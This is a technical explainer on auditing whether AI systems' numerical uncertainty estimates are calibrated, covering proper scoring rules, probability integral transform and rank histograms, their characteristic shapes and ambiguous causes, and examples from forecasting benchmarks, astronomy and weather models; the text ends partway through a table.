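# Checking whether AI uncertainty estimates are calibrated across a whole question set

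## What a predictive distribution is and why it must be checked in bulk

An AI system that answers a numerical question can also state its uncertainty, by giving a range or by assigning probabilities to all possible values. The system is calibrated if outcomes agree with these statements at the stated rates, so that 90% of its 90% ranges contain the true value. Calibration matters wherever someone acts on the uncertainty as well as the answer. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) opens with the example of a robot near a cliff edge, which must keep a wider margin when its position estimate is poor. Classical engineering methods such as the Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for tracking a position from noisy sensors, derive their error bars from first principles. Neural networks have no comparable guarantee, and Valentin argues that only testing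 against outcomes can support a claim that they are calibrated.

Testing calibration takes more than one answer. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) put 1,000 numerical forecasting questions to language models. One question was how large the annual silver supply deficit would be in 2025, and the answer was 117.6 million ounces. Suppose a model had given a 90% interval of 125 to 175 million ounces. The outcome falls outside that interval, but even a perfectly calibrated model misses with one in ten of its 90% intervals, so neither a single miss nor a single hit would show whether the model is calibrated.

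Now suppose that the model answers 100 unrelated questions with 90% intervals. If it is calibrated, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. Thirteen misses would be unremarkable, and 16 or more would still occur by chance about 4% of the time. Forty misses would be ten standard deviations above the mean, and a calibrated model would produce that many with probability about 3 in 10¹⁵. The intervals are therefore miscalibrated as a set, although nobody can tell which of the 40 missed intervals were badly stated, since about ten would have missed anyway. Qin and Andriushchenko found a miss rate close to this in one model, DeepSeek v3.2, whose 90% intervals contained the outcome only 61.5% of the time.

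It is harder to infer that a model is calibrated than that it is miscalibrated. A calibrated model would produce ten misses in 100 on average, but a model with moderately narrow intervals can produce the same number by luck. *Forecast evaluation I* (Thorarinsdottir, 2021) therefore describes the aim of such checks as detecting miscalibration, since they cannot prove calibration.

### The basic terms

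An interval summarizes a **predictive distribution**, the full set of probabilities that a model assigns to the possible values. Suppose that the model's predictive distribution for the silver question was a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 150 million ounces and a standard deviation of 15 million. The **cumulative distribution function**, or CDF, describes the same distribution by giving, for each value y, the probability F(y) that the model assigned to values at or below y. Here F(150) = 0.5 and F(117.6) is about 0.015, so the model gave a probability of only about 1.5% to a deficit as small as the real one or smaller. The histograms in the next section are built from the values of F at the actual outcomes.

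A **quantile** is the value at which the CDF reaches a given probability. The 5% quantile of the silver distribution is about 125 and the 95% quantile is about 175, so the central 90% **interval** runs from about 125 to about 175. **Coverage** is the share of questions whose outcome lies inside the stated interval. The auditor compares it with the nominal level, here 90%.

Calibration requires more than correct coverage at one level. A model can cover 90% of outcomes with its 90% intervals but only 30% with its 50% intervals, or all its misses can fall on the same side. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998) point out in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management* that a correct predictive distribution makes the intervals at every level correct at once. Probabilistic calibration requires this across the question set as a whole, so that 5% of outcomes fall below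 the 5% quantiles, 30% below the 30% quantiles, and so on. Conditional calibration is stricter and requires the same within every group of questions that could be identified beforehand. No finite set of answers can fully test conditional calibration, so Valentin and most of the literature use probabilistic calibration.

**Sharpness** is how narrow the predictive distributions are, regardless of the outcomes. The silver interval is 50 million ounces wide, which could be measured before the outcome was known. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes.

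### The forms in which AI systems state uncertainty

Few systems print a whole distribution. The common forms differ in how much of the CDF they fix.

- **An interval.** The main prompt in QuantSightBench asks for a lower bound, a median and an upper bound at a stated level. Language models also volunteer ranges. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1 for the population of Montreal in 2027, it gave 4.76 million with a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million. A range like this has no nominal level, so there is nothing to compare its coverage with.
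- **A few quantiles.** The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected epidemic forecasts from many research teams, required the median and 11 central intervals, or 23 quantiles in all, as Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe.
- **A value with an error bar**, such as 150 ± 15. This fixes the whole distribution only if the reader also assumes its shape, usually the normal one.
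- **A set of samples.** Weather centres run a model many times from slightly different starting points, and a robot may carry a cloud of possible positions. With a language model, one can ask the same question repeatedly and collect the answers.
- **A probability for a yes/no question.** "Will the deficit exceed 120 million ounces?" picks out a single point of the CDF. The silver distribution above implies a probability of 1 − F(120), or about 98%, and the answer was no.

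*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) also covers conformal prediction in its survey of methods used with language models. Conformal prediction builds a set of answers with a statistical guarantee of coverage. The guarantee comes from a procedure applied to the model's outputs, so it does not show that the model's own statements of uncertainty are reliable.

### Proper scoring rules

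The usual way to grade a probabilistic answer is a scoring rule, a formula that turns a predictive distribution and an outcome into a number. Under the convention now common, which Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, also follow, the number is a penalty and lower is better. Write S(P, Q) for the expected penalty of a forecaster who states the distribution P when the outcome really follows Q. The rule is proper if

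S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

so that a forecaster who believes Q can do no better than to state Q. It is strictly proper if every other statement does worse.

Some natural-looking scores fail this condition, such as the probability density that a forecaster placed on the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that this score encourages forecasters to exaggerate their confidence. A forecaster who believes the outcome follows a standard normal distribution gets a higher score on average by stating a narrow uniform distribution around its centre.

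**The log score** takes the logarithm of that density and is strictly proper:

LogS(P, y) = −log p(y),

where p is the density of P. The silver forecast scores 5.96 (with natural logarithms). Had its standard deviation been 30 instead of 15, it would have scored 4.90, since the wider curve has more density out at 117.6. Only the density at the outcome counts, so the score gives no credit for probability placed nearby, and it is infinite if the forecast ruled the outcome out. The organisers of FluSight, a US influenza forecasting challenge, put a limit on the penalty for this reason, and Bracher and colleagues note that the limit made the score improper.

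**The continuous ranked probability score**, or CRPS, compares the whole CDF with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The result is in the unit of the question. The silver forecast scores 24.1 million ounces, while a bare statement of "150" would score its absolute error, 32.4. An equivalent formula is E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|, where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, and this makes the score easy to estimate for systems that answer with samples.

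**The Winkler interval score** needs only an interval. For bounds a and b at nominal level 1 − α, it is

IS(a, b; y) = (b − a) + (2/α)(a − y)·1{y < a} + (2/α)(y − b)·1{y > b}.

The first term adds the interval's width, and the other two add a penalty proportional to the distance of a miss. With α = 0.1, the silver interval scores 50 for its width and 20 × (125 − 117.6) = 148 for the miss, or 198 in total. An interval from 110 to 190 would have contained the outcome and scored 80. Because a question about populations would outweigh one about percentages, Qin and Andriushchenko apply the formula to the logarithms of the bounds and the outcome. The silver interval then scores 1.56.

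### Why a score does not show what is wrong

These scores are good for choosing between systems that answered the same questions. They are much less useful to an auditor who wants to know whether one system's uncertainty estimates are calibrated and, if not, how they are wrong.

*Rewarding Honesty vs Rewarding Accuracy* (Cooke, 2022) gives a simple example of how scoring can miss wrong probabilities. An expert states a probability of ½ for heads on each of 100 coin tosses. Each familiar proper score gives the same penalty for heads as for tails, so the expert's total is the same whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, even though the stated probabilities are plainly wrong in the second case.

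On numerical questions, different faults can lower the expected log score by the same amount. Suppose the outcomes follow a normal distribution and three systems also state normal distributions. The first states half the correct standard deviation, and the second states 3.55 times the correct one. The third states the correct standard deviation, but its mean is 1.27 standard deviations too high. All three have the same expected log score, to within rounding, but the first needs wider distributions, the second narrower ones and the third lower ones. Histograms of where the outcomes fell within each system's distributions would show which fault each one has.

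A mean score also mixes the system's faults with the difficulty of the questions. Waghmare and Ziegel give the standard decomposition:

mean score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is the loss from stating distributions that don't match the outcomes on the questions where the system states them. Discrimination is the gain from telling questions apart, compared with giving the same overall distribution every time. Uncertainty is how much the outcomes vary, whatever the system predicts. A perfectly calibrated system can therefore score poorly if the questions are hard. The interval score is somewhat more informative than the others because Bracher and colleagues can split it into the interval's width and separate penalties for outcomes below and above the interval, but this split doesn't show how large a calibrated system's penalties should be.

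Proper scores can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasts is better. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turned out to be 190, one with a mean of 60 and one with a mean of 80 and a narrower spread. The first has the better log score because its heavier tail gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The second does better on an average of interval scores at several levels because it lay closer to 190. More data does not remove such conflicts. Diebold and colleagues proved that no ranking of two wrong distributions can suit every user, but that the correct distribution is at least as good as any other for all users. They concluded that one should check whether the distributions are correct before asking which is best.

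### Where the check comes from

Rosenblatt's 1952 paper *Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation* described how to turn any continuous distribution into a uniform one by passing each value through the distribution's CDF. Gneiting and colleagues trace the idea back at least to Karl Pearson in 1933. In 1984, the statistician Philip Dawid proposed using it to assess forecasters. He also held that an assessment should use only the forecasts and the outcomes. This principle is convenient for auditing AI systems because a check that follows it needs no access to a model's internals.

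Diebold and colleagues brought the method to economics, where banks had begun to forecast whole distributions of portfolio values. They recommended histograms alongside formal tests, because a test that rejects a forecaster generally doesn't show why the forecasts failed. Meteorologists developed nearly the same histogram for ensembles, the sets of repeated model runs described above. In 1996 and 1997, three groups independently proposed plotting the rank of the observed value among the ensemble's members.

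Gneiting and colleagues then set the goal that most later work has adopted, which is to maximise sharpness (the narrowness of the distributions) subject to calibration. A system that forecasts Seattle's maximum temperature on every 4 July from the historical record for that date will be calibrated as long as the climate is stable, but its distributions will be wider than those of a forecaster who has looked at that week's weather. Sharpness is a reason to prefer one forecaster over another only if both are calibrated.

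### How this differs from expected calibration error

In machine learning, "calibration" more often refers to yes/no confidences: the system answers a question and states a probability that the answer is right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The auditor sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence and compares, within each bin, the average confidence with the share of correct answers:

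ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in the bin and N the total. If a system gives 200 answers, 50 of them with a confidence of about 80%, and 30 of those 50 are correct, that bin adds 50/200 × 0.20 = 0.05 to the error.

ECE also compares stated rates with observed ones over many questions, and pooling causes some of the same problems. Lin and colleagues computed a version of it at successive points in AI agents' work and found that an average over all the points could hide overconfidence that appeared only late in a task. But ECE works only for answers that are right or wrong. An estimate of 150 for the silver deficit is wrong, as almost any exact number would be, so to mark it the auditor would have to choose a tolerance and discard the rest of the distribution. The absolute value in the formula also removes the sign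 of each gap, so a system that is too confident gets the same total as one that is too cautious by equal amounts.

With yes/no confidences, each question fixes the event, and the system gives a probability that varies from question to question. With predictive distributions, the auditor can instead choose one probability, say 5%, and read the matching threshold off each distribution, such as 125 million ounces for silver or some number of people for Montreal. Every question in the set then tests the same claim, that 5% of outcomes fall below their thresholds, and the auditor can repeat the count at any other level without querying the system again.

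## The probability integral transform and the shapes of its histogram

The probability integral transform, or PIT, turns each outcome into its level within the distribution that the system stated for it. If F is the stated CDF and y is the outcome, the **PIT value** is

u = F(y).

For the silver forecast described earlier, the PIT value is about 0.015. An outcome at the stated median has a PIT value of 0.5, and one far into the upper tail has a value near 1. PIT values have no unit, so an auditor can pool a question about silver with one about the population of Montreal. The **PIT histogram** shows how many values fall into each of, say, ten equal bins between 0 and 1. If the system is probabilistically calibrated, the histogram is flat apart from chance variation.

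### Why the histogram should be flat

Suppose that y really does follow F, and that F is continuous and strictly increasing, so that each probability p has exactly one quantile F⁻¹(p). Then, as Soch (2021) shows in *Probability integral transform using cumulative distribution function*,

P(u ≤ p) = P(F(y) ≤ p) = P(y ≤ F⁻¹(p)) = F(F⁻¹(p)) = p.

The second step applies F⁻¹ to both sides of the inequality, and the third uses the definition of a CDF. A quantity that lies at or below p with probability p, for every p between 0 and 1, is uniform. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of F, so the system can state a different kind of distribution for every question.

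F doesn't have to be strictly increasing. A forecaster might give no probability to the values between two plausible ranges, which makes F flat there. The University of Bath's lecture notes *The Probability Integral Transform* prove that u is still uniform, because an outcome that follows F has zero probability of landing in such a gap. But F does need to be continuous. If it has jumps, the notes establish only that P(u ≤ p) ≤ p, so a correct forecaster's PIT values can skew high, and whole-number outcomes or forecasts made of samples need an adjustment.

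The outcome of question i follows some unknown distribution Gᵢ, which may differ from the stated distribution Fᵢ. The outcome falls at or below the stated p quantile with probability Gᵢ(Fᵢ⁻¹(p)). Gneiting and colleagues call forecasts probabilistically calibrated if, for every p, the average of these probabilities across questions approaches p as the number of questions grows. Because only the average has to approach p, errors on some questions can cancel errors on others.

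### Coverage at every level

An outcome lies at or below the stated p quantile exactly when its PIT value is at most p, so the share of PIT values below 0.05 is the share of outcomes below the 5% quantiles. The share between 0.2 and 0.7 is the coverage of the intervals from the 20% quantile to the 70% quantile, and it should be half. PIT values are uniform exactly when every such interval has the correct coverage, whether or not it is centred on the median.

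A calibration curve shows the same information by plotting the share of outcomes below the stated p quantiles against p. For calibrated estimates, the curve should follow the diagonal. *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry* (2022) uses this curve alongside the histogram. Podsztavek, Jordan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automatic Miscalibration Diagnosis* that the two plots are equivalent, since the histogram estimates the density of the PIT values and the curve estimates their CDF.

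For intervals centred on the median there is a shortcut. The central interval at level c runs from the (1 − c)/2 quantile to the (1 + c)/2 quantile, so it contains the outcome exactly when

|2u − 1| ≤ c.

This **folded PIT value** is the level of the narrowest central interval that contains the outcome. For silver it is about 0.97, so the 90% and 95% intervals missed the outcome and a 98% interval would have contained it. The empirical CDF of the folded values over the question set is the coverage curve. Its height at 0.9, for example, is the coverage of the 90% intervals.

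Folding the PIT values discards which side of the median each outcome fell on. Suppose the PIT values are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, so that every outcome lies above the stated median. The folded values are then uniform and every central interval has exactly the right coverage, even though the system's median was too low on every question. An auditor who has the coverage curve for central intervals therefore still needs the unfolded histogram.

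### The basic shapes, with numbers

If both the stated distributions and the outcomes are normal, the whole histogram follows from one formula. Let the outcomes lie on average b stated standard deviations above the stated mean, and let their true standard deviation be k times the stated one. With Φ for the CDF of the standard normal distribution,

P(u ≤ p) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − b) / k).

If the stated standard deviation is half the true one, then k = 2 and b = 0. The 10% quantile of a standard normal distribution is −1.28, so the lowest bin holds Φ(−0.64), or 26% of the outcomes, instead of 10%. The table gives the long-run share in every bin for this and four other faults. In the last two columns, the stated mean and standard deviation are correct and only the shape of the outcomes' distribution changes. In the heavy-tailed case, outcomes follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom,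 which produces extreme values far more often than a normal distribution. In the skewed case, they follow a gamma distribution with a skewness of 1, which has a long upper tail.

| PIT bin | Stated SD half the true one | Stated SD double the true one | Outcomes half an SD high | Outcomes heavy-tailed | Outcomes skewed upwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 26.1% | 0.5% | 3.7% | 5.7% | 5.8% |
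| 0.1–0.2 | 7.6% | 4.1% | 5.2% | 6.4% | 14.6% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 6.0% | 10.1% | 6.3% | 9.5% | 13.8% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 5.3% | 15.9% | 7.3% | 13.0% | 12.0% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 5.0% | 19.4% | 8.3% | 15.5% | 10.5% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 5.0% | 19.4% | 9.4% | 15.5% | 9.2% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 5.3% | 15.9% | 10.7% | 13.0% | 8.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 6.0% | 10.1% | 12.4% | 9.5% | 7.6% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 7.6% | 4.1% | 14.9% | 6.4% | 7.4% |
| 0.9–1 | 26.1% | 0.5% | 21.7% | 5.7% | 10.8% |
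| **Coverage of 50% intervals** | 26% | 82% | 45% | 67% | 51% |
| **Coverage of 90% intervals** | 59% | 99.9% | 86% | 93% | 93% |

Distributions that are too narrow give a **U shape**, because too many outcomes fall in the tails. Distributions that are too wide give a **hump**, because the outcomes cluster around the stated medians. A bias gives a **slope**. If the system's estimates are too low, the histogram rises to the right, because outcomes tend to fall high in the stated distributions.

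The slope is hard to detect from coverage alone. A bias of half a standard deviation lowers the coverage of 90% intervals only to 86%, but it puts almost six times as many outcomes in the top bin as in the bottom one. Most misses are also on one side, with 12.6% of outcomes above the intervals and 1.6% below them.

The mean and variance of the PIT values give a quick numerical way to detect the same faults. A uniform variable has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12, or 0.083. The bias in the table raises the mean to 0.64. Halving the stated standard deviation raises the variance to 0.148, and doubling it lowers the variance to 0.032. *The Probability Integral Transform (PIT)*, a tutorial for the Python package `scores`, demonstrates both checks on 10,000 simulated outcomes with smaller faults, such as a stated standard deviation too small by a factor of 1.3. By the formula above, that fault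 still puts 16% of outcomes in each end bin.

### Wrong tails and wrong skew

In the heavy-tailed column, about 1.3% of outcomes fall outside the central 99.8% intervals, more than six times the stated 0.2%. Yet the distributions look too wide, because the middle bins are overfull, the end bins are half empty and the 90% intervals cover 93% of outcomes. A developer who narrowed the distributions in response would worsen the system's worst failure, the surplus of extreme outcomes. A ten-bin histogram can't show this surplus, which sits in the outermost thousandth at each end, because a larger shortage of moderately extreme outcomes in the same bin offsets it. An auditor who cares about rare large errors has to check the ends separately, with narrower bins or the coverage of very wide intervals.

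Skewed outcomes produce a wave-shaped histogram. The one in the table starts low, peaks in the second bin, declines to the ninth and rises again in the tenth. The centred 50% and 90% intervals contain 51% and 93% of the outcomes, which is close to nominal, but 6.8% of the outcomes lie above the 90% intervals and only 0.6% below. *On the number of bins in a rank histogram* (2020), which studies the version of the histogram that meteorologists use for ensembles, warns that such waves can also come from a bias combined with the wrong spread.

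An off-centre peak also reflects a mixture of errors. For normal forecasts, the histogram peaks in the interior only if the stated distributions are too wide, and the peak moves away from 0.5 if they are also biased. For example, if the stated standard deviation is double the true one and the estimates are too high by about 0.4 of a stated standard deviation, the peak is at 0.3.

One AI system produced several of these shapes. *Homogeneous Stellar Parameters from Heterogeneous Spectra with Deep Learning* (2026) describes a neural network that estimates the temperature, composition, distance and age of stars from light recorded by several telescope surveys. On spectra from the APOGEE survey, the histograms for most quantities were hump-shaped. The histogram for cobalt abundance peaked near 0.3, and the network did systematically overestimate cobalt. The histogram for distance leaned towards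 1, consistent with the network's measured tendency to underestimate distance. For phosphorus, which is hard to measure, nearly all PIT values were close to 0.5 because the error bars were so much larger than the actual errors that they were almost uninformative.

Many of the histograms for spectra from the Gaia satellite were roughly flat with spikes at 0 and 1. This shape indicates a system that is well calibrated on most cases and very wrong on a few. If 95% of a system's answers are calibrated and the other 5% miss by a huge margin, equally often in each direction, each end bin holds 12% and every other bin 9.5%. The 90% intervals then cover 85.5% of outcomes, almost the same as for the biased system in the table, but the remedy is different. Widening every distribution would make the calibrated answers underconfident without fixing the bad ones, so the developer needs to find out which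 inputs cause the large misses.

### Spikes inside the histogram

Spikes can also appear at particular values between 0 and 1. Biegert, Resin and colleagues found them in a popular method for adding uncertainty to a model that gives only single-number predictions (*On the Calibration of Isotonic Distributional Regression*, 2026). The method groups past cases in which the model predicted similar values. It then uses the share of a group's outcomes below a threshold as the probability that a new outcome will fall below it. A group of six cases can give only the probabilities 0, 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 5/6 and 1, so the PIT value of a new outcome must be one of these. Any group with an even number of cases can produce 1/2, but only groups whose size is a multiple of three can produce 1/3. The frequency of a fraction is therefore roughly proportional to 1 over its denominator, and the tallest spike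 is at 1/2.

Biegert and colleagues applied the method to wind speed predictions from an AI weather model and compared the results with the weather of 2020. A histogram with 17 bins looked close to flat, but one with 100 bins had clear spikes at 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4 and 3/4. A simulation with 2 million PIT values gave the same pattern. Earlier users had reported good calibration, probably because they used the usual 10 to 20 bins. Smoothing the distributions removed the spikes but introduced some milder departures from flatness. The fault barely affects the average score, since smoothing changed the mean CRPS only from 0.4397 to 0.4395.

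*On the number of bins in a rank histogram* recommends about ten bins. It argues that three are enough to show a slope, a U or a hump, that six or eight show an S-shape, and that it is hard to imagine an informative shape that needs more. This is sensible for a few hundred questions, because chance makes narrow bins very uneven. With many thousands of PIT values, however, the spikes are an informative shape that does need more bins, and adding a second plot with fine bins has no drawback.

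### Shapes with more than one cause

People usually read a U-shaped histogram as a sign that the system is overconfident. Hamill's *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) showed that a U can also come from biases that differ between groups of forecasts. Suppose a system always states the correct standard deviation, but its estimates are one standard deviation too low on half the questions and one too high on the other half. In a ten-bin histogram of all the questions, the five bins on each side hold 20.0%, 9.8%, 7.5%, 6.5% and 6.1%, from the outermost bin inward. An unbiased system whose stated standard deviations are two-thirds of the true ones gives 19.6%, 9.1%, 7.6%, 7.0% and 6.7%. Telling these two histograms apart would take thousands of questions.

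A developer who mistook the biased system for an overconfident one might multiply its standard deviations by 1.5. The histogram would then look nearly flat, with between 9.0% and 11.4% in every bin, but the estimates would be as biased as before. In *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, Dirkson and Buehner (2025) warn weather centres that adjusting the spread after such a misreading can make forecasts worse even as the histogram improves. *GenCast* (2023), which describes an AI weather model, treats U shapes and humps as evidence about spread only on the assumption that biases are fairly small.

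If the auditor can guess what distinguishes the groups, plotting a separate histogram for each will show whether the U comes from opposite biases or from overconfidence. In the example, the group with low estimates would have 39% of its outcomes in the top bin and 1% in the bottom bin, and the other group would have the reverse. An overconfident system would produce a U in both groups. The pooled histogram doesn't show how to divide the questions, so the auditor needs other information, such as the topic or the date.

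Hamill and Scheuerer (2021), in *Improving Ensemble Weather Prediction System Initialization*, compared the temperatures from which the European weather centre ECMWF started its 2018 forecasts with independent estimates based on weather stations in the United States. They smoothed the differences over time at each location to separate errors that persisted for weeks from errors that changed from day to day. The persistent errors were commonly 1 °C or more. Only the remaining errors were a fair test of the stated spread, and they suggested that it was too large in some areas and too small in others.

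Errors in the recorded outcomes also change the histogram's shape. If the "true" values are noisy measurements and the auditor ignores the noise, the outcomes scatter more widely than the system predicted, and a calibrated system produces a U-shaped histogram. The stellar network's histogram had a hump instead, mainly because its developers had added the published uncertainty of the reference values to that of the network, and the reference uncertainties for APOGEE were too large. A histogram based on the reference uncertainties alone had the same hump, so the network was not the main source of it.

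| Shape | Usual reading | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| U | Distributions too narrow | Opposite biases in different groups; noise in the recorded outcomes |
| Hump | Distributions too wide | Outcomes with heavier tails than stated; overstated uncertainty in the recorded outcomes |
| Slope | Bias in one direction | A jump in the stated CDF that the auditor ignored |
| Wave | Wrong skew | Bias together with the wrong spread |
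| Spikes at 0 and 1 | A few very large misses | Stated ranges that exclude possible outcomes |
| Spikes elsewhere | Step-shaped stated distributions | Many answers with the same rounded probabilities |

### Reading histograms automatically

Podsztavek and colleagues trained a small neural network, which they call an interpreter, to analyze PIT histograms so that users wouldn't have to. It takes a histogram with 20 bins and estimates the distribution that the outcomes followed, on a scale where the stated distribution is a standard normal curve. Plotting the two curves together shows whether the outcomes were more spread out, shifted or skewed compared with the forecasts.

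The interpreter was trained on artificial histograms of 10,000 PIT values each. The forecast was always the standard normal distribution, and the outcomes came from a random mixture of two normal distributions with varying separation, weights and widths. Such mixtures can imitate biases, wrong spread, skew and double peaks. Training minimised the gap between the interpreter's estimated CDF and the true CDF of the outcomes.

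They first tested it on an artificial problem in which each input had two plausible answers, one positive and one negative, but the forecasting model could output only a single bell curve. The interpreter correctly estimated an outcome distribution with two peaks. On two standard data sets, one of song release years and one of protein properties, it estimated distributions skewed to the right. Podsztavek and colleagues then replaced the bell curves with mixtures of five normal distributions, which can be skewed. The mean CRPS fell from 4.32 to 4.04 on songs and from 2.34 to 1.94 on proteins. It fell less, from 2.18 to 2.09, on a power plant data set where the original histogram was already nearly flat.

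The evidence that the diagnoses are right is thin. Podsztavek and colleagues observe that the histograms implied by the interpreter's estimates match the originals, but they don't report how often it identifies the correct cause. Matching histograms can't establish this, because different causes can produce the same histogram. The improved scores are not decisive either, because a more flexible distribution would often improve them whatever the fault. The interpreter also assumes that outcomes deviate from the forecasts in the same way on every question. If half the questions have a bias of +1 and half a bias of −1, the pooled outcomes follow a mixture of two normal distributions, and the interpreter would apply that mixture to each question. Its description of the mismatch is easier to read than the histogram, but it cannot resolve Hamill's ambiguity.

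### Similar calibration errors, opposite faults

Many machine learning papers skip the histogram and report one number for the distance between the calibration curve and the diagonal. Mifsut Benet, Kassaï Koupaï and colleagues (2026), in *TORNADO*, use the root mean squared calibration error. With Ĝ(p) for the share of PIT values at or below p, they compute

RMSCE = √( (1/M) Σ (Ĝ(pₘ) − pₘ)² )

over M = 50 evenly spaced levels. Squaring removes the sign of each gap. For the normal forecasters in the table above, halving the standard deviation and doubling it give exactly the same error in the long run, about 0.114, because the two calibration curves are mirror images in the diagonal.

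The same thing happened with real models in the study. Mifsut Benet and colleagues trained four generative models to predict how a simulated fluid would move: their own method, TORNADO, which learns how much randomness to add in each state of the fluid; a diffusion model sampled with DDIM; a flow matching model; and a stochastic interpolant. Each model produced 16 possible futures for each starting state. The table shows the results over 20 time steps on Kolmogorov flow, a turbulent flow driven by a wave-shaped force.

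| Model | Calibration error | Coverage of 95% intervals | Mean width of 95% intervals | Mean CRPS | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM | 0.095 | 63.2% | 0.52 | 0.188 | U |
| Stochastic interpolant | 0.106 | 99.0% | 2.04 | 0.224 | Hump |
| Flow matching | 0.203 | 28.4% | 0.16 | 0.163 | Steep U |
| TORNADO | 0.039 | 80.0% | 0.62 | 0.145 | Nearly flat, slightly high at the ends |

DDIM and the stochastic interpolant have about the same calibration error, but DDIM's 95% intervals miss more than a third of the outcomes, while the interpolant's miss one in a hundred and are four times as wide. DDIM needs more spread and the interpolant needs less. Neither calibration error nor the CRPS shows which change a model needs. The CRPS also ranks flow matching second, although that model's 95% intervals miss more than 70% of the outcomes. TORNADO has the lowest calibration error of the four models,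 but its 95% intervals cover only 80% of the outcomes.

The type of miscalibration also depended on the task. The interpolant's histogram had a hump on Kolmogorov flow, but it was slightly high at both ends on global weather data and had too many low PIT values on images of flames. On longer runs of Kolmogorov flow, the interpolant's spread matched its errors better. Mifsut Benet and colleagues attribute this to growing errors catching up with a spread that had been too large from the start.

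## Turning an AI system's answers into PIT values

An auditor can compute u = F(y) exactly only if the system states a full, continuous CDF. With other forms of answer, the auditor can only narrow u to a range. On the silver question, for example, a central 90% interval of 125 to 175 million ounces shows only that the PIT value of the outcome, 117.6 million, was below 0.05.

| Form of answer | What the auditor learns about u |
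|---|---|
| Continuous CDF | Its exact value |
| m samples | Which of m + 1 equal ranges it belongs in |
| Five quantiles | Which of six ranges it lies in |
| Central 90% interval | Whether it is below 0.05, above 0.95 or in between |
| Probabilities for whole numbers | That it lies between F(y − 1) and F(y) |
| Probability p of "yes" | Whether it is above 1 − p (yes) or below it (no) |

### Samples

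Suppose a system answers the silver question nine times, with 128, 135, 141, 146, 150, 155, 160, 166 and 174 million ounces. The auditor computes the outcome's **rank**, which is 1 plus the number of samples below it. The silver outcome is below all nine samples, so its rank is 1. An outcome could also fall in one of the eight gaps between samples or above them all, which makes ten possible ranks. In general, m samples give m + 1 possible ranks.

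If the outcome follows the distribution that produced the samples, it behaves like a tenth draw. It is then equally likely to be the smallest of the ten values, the second smallest and so on, so each rank has a probability of 1/10. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) proves that this holds whatever the shape of the distribution. The **rank histogram** shows how often each rank occurs over the question set, and auditors read it like a PIT histogram. They should draw new samples for each question, because ranks computed against one shared set are not independent.

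The number of samples limits how far into the tails you can check. With nine samples, the outcome should fall between the smallest and largest 80% of the time. Checking a 90% range this way takes 19 samples, and a 98% range takes 99. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, also warn that samples lose most of their precision in the tails.

Ten samples give 11 ranks, which don't fit into ten equal bins. *On the number of bins in a rank histogram* solves this by spreading each rank r at random over its share of the scale:

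u = (r − 1 + V) / (m + 1),

where V is a random number between 0 and 1. The resulting values fit any number of bins.

Two shortcuts can make a calibrated system look miscalibrated. One is to use the share of samples at or below the outcome as u. With ten samples, this share can take 11 values (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1). If there are ten bins, one end bin receives two of these values and holds 18% of the outcomes, while each of the others holds 9%. The tutorial for scores shows a small version of the same effect with 100 samples and 20 bins. The other shortcut is to fit a normal curve to a few samples, which introduces an error that ranks avoid. Even if five samples come from exactly the right normal distribution, the 90% interval of a curve with their mean and standard deviation contains the outcome only 79% of the time.

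Language models often answer in round numbers, so the outcome may equal some of the samples. The standard remedy is to choose the outcome's rank at random from the t + 1 ranks it could have, where t is the number of samples equal to it. For example, an outcome with four samples below it and three equal to it receives rank 5, 6, 7 or 8. *IRENE* (2026), which describes an AI model for short-range rainfall forecasts over Italy, uses this method.

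If the observation and all the samples are tied, the observation's rank is random and only flattens the histogram. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026), a study of generative rainfall models, therefore leaves out places where the observation and all 20 samples show no rain. This rule treats the observation and the samples alike, so it doesn't distort the check. Leaving out every place where the observation was dry would distort it, because the remaining observations would be too wet compared with the samples, even for a perfect forecaster.

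With a language model, a rank histogram tests the distribution of sampled answers. This distribution depends on settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. It can also differ from the interval the same model gives when asked for one, so the two need separate checks.

### A few quantiles

Suppose a system states its 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles. For the normal silver forecast, these are about 125, 140, 150, 160 and 175 million ounces. The quantiles divide the scale into six cells, and the auditor only has to count how many outcomes fall in each. The table shows the expected counts for 200 questions.

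| Range of u | Calibrated | Stated SD half the true one | Bar height in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.05 | 10 | 41 | 4.1 |
| 0.05–0.25 | 40 | 33 | 0.8 |
| 0.25–0.5 | 50 | 26 | 0.5 |
| 0.5–0.75 | 50 | 26 | 0.5 |
| 0.75–0.95 | 40 | 33 | 0.8 |
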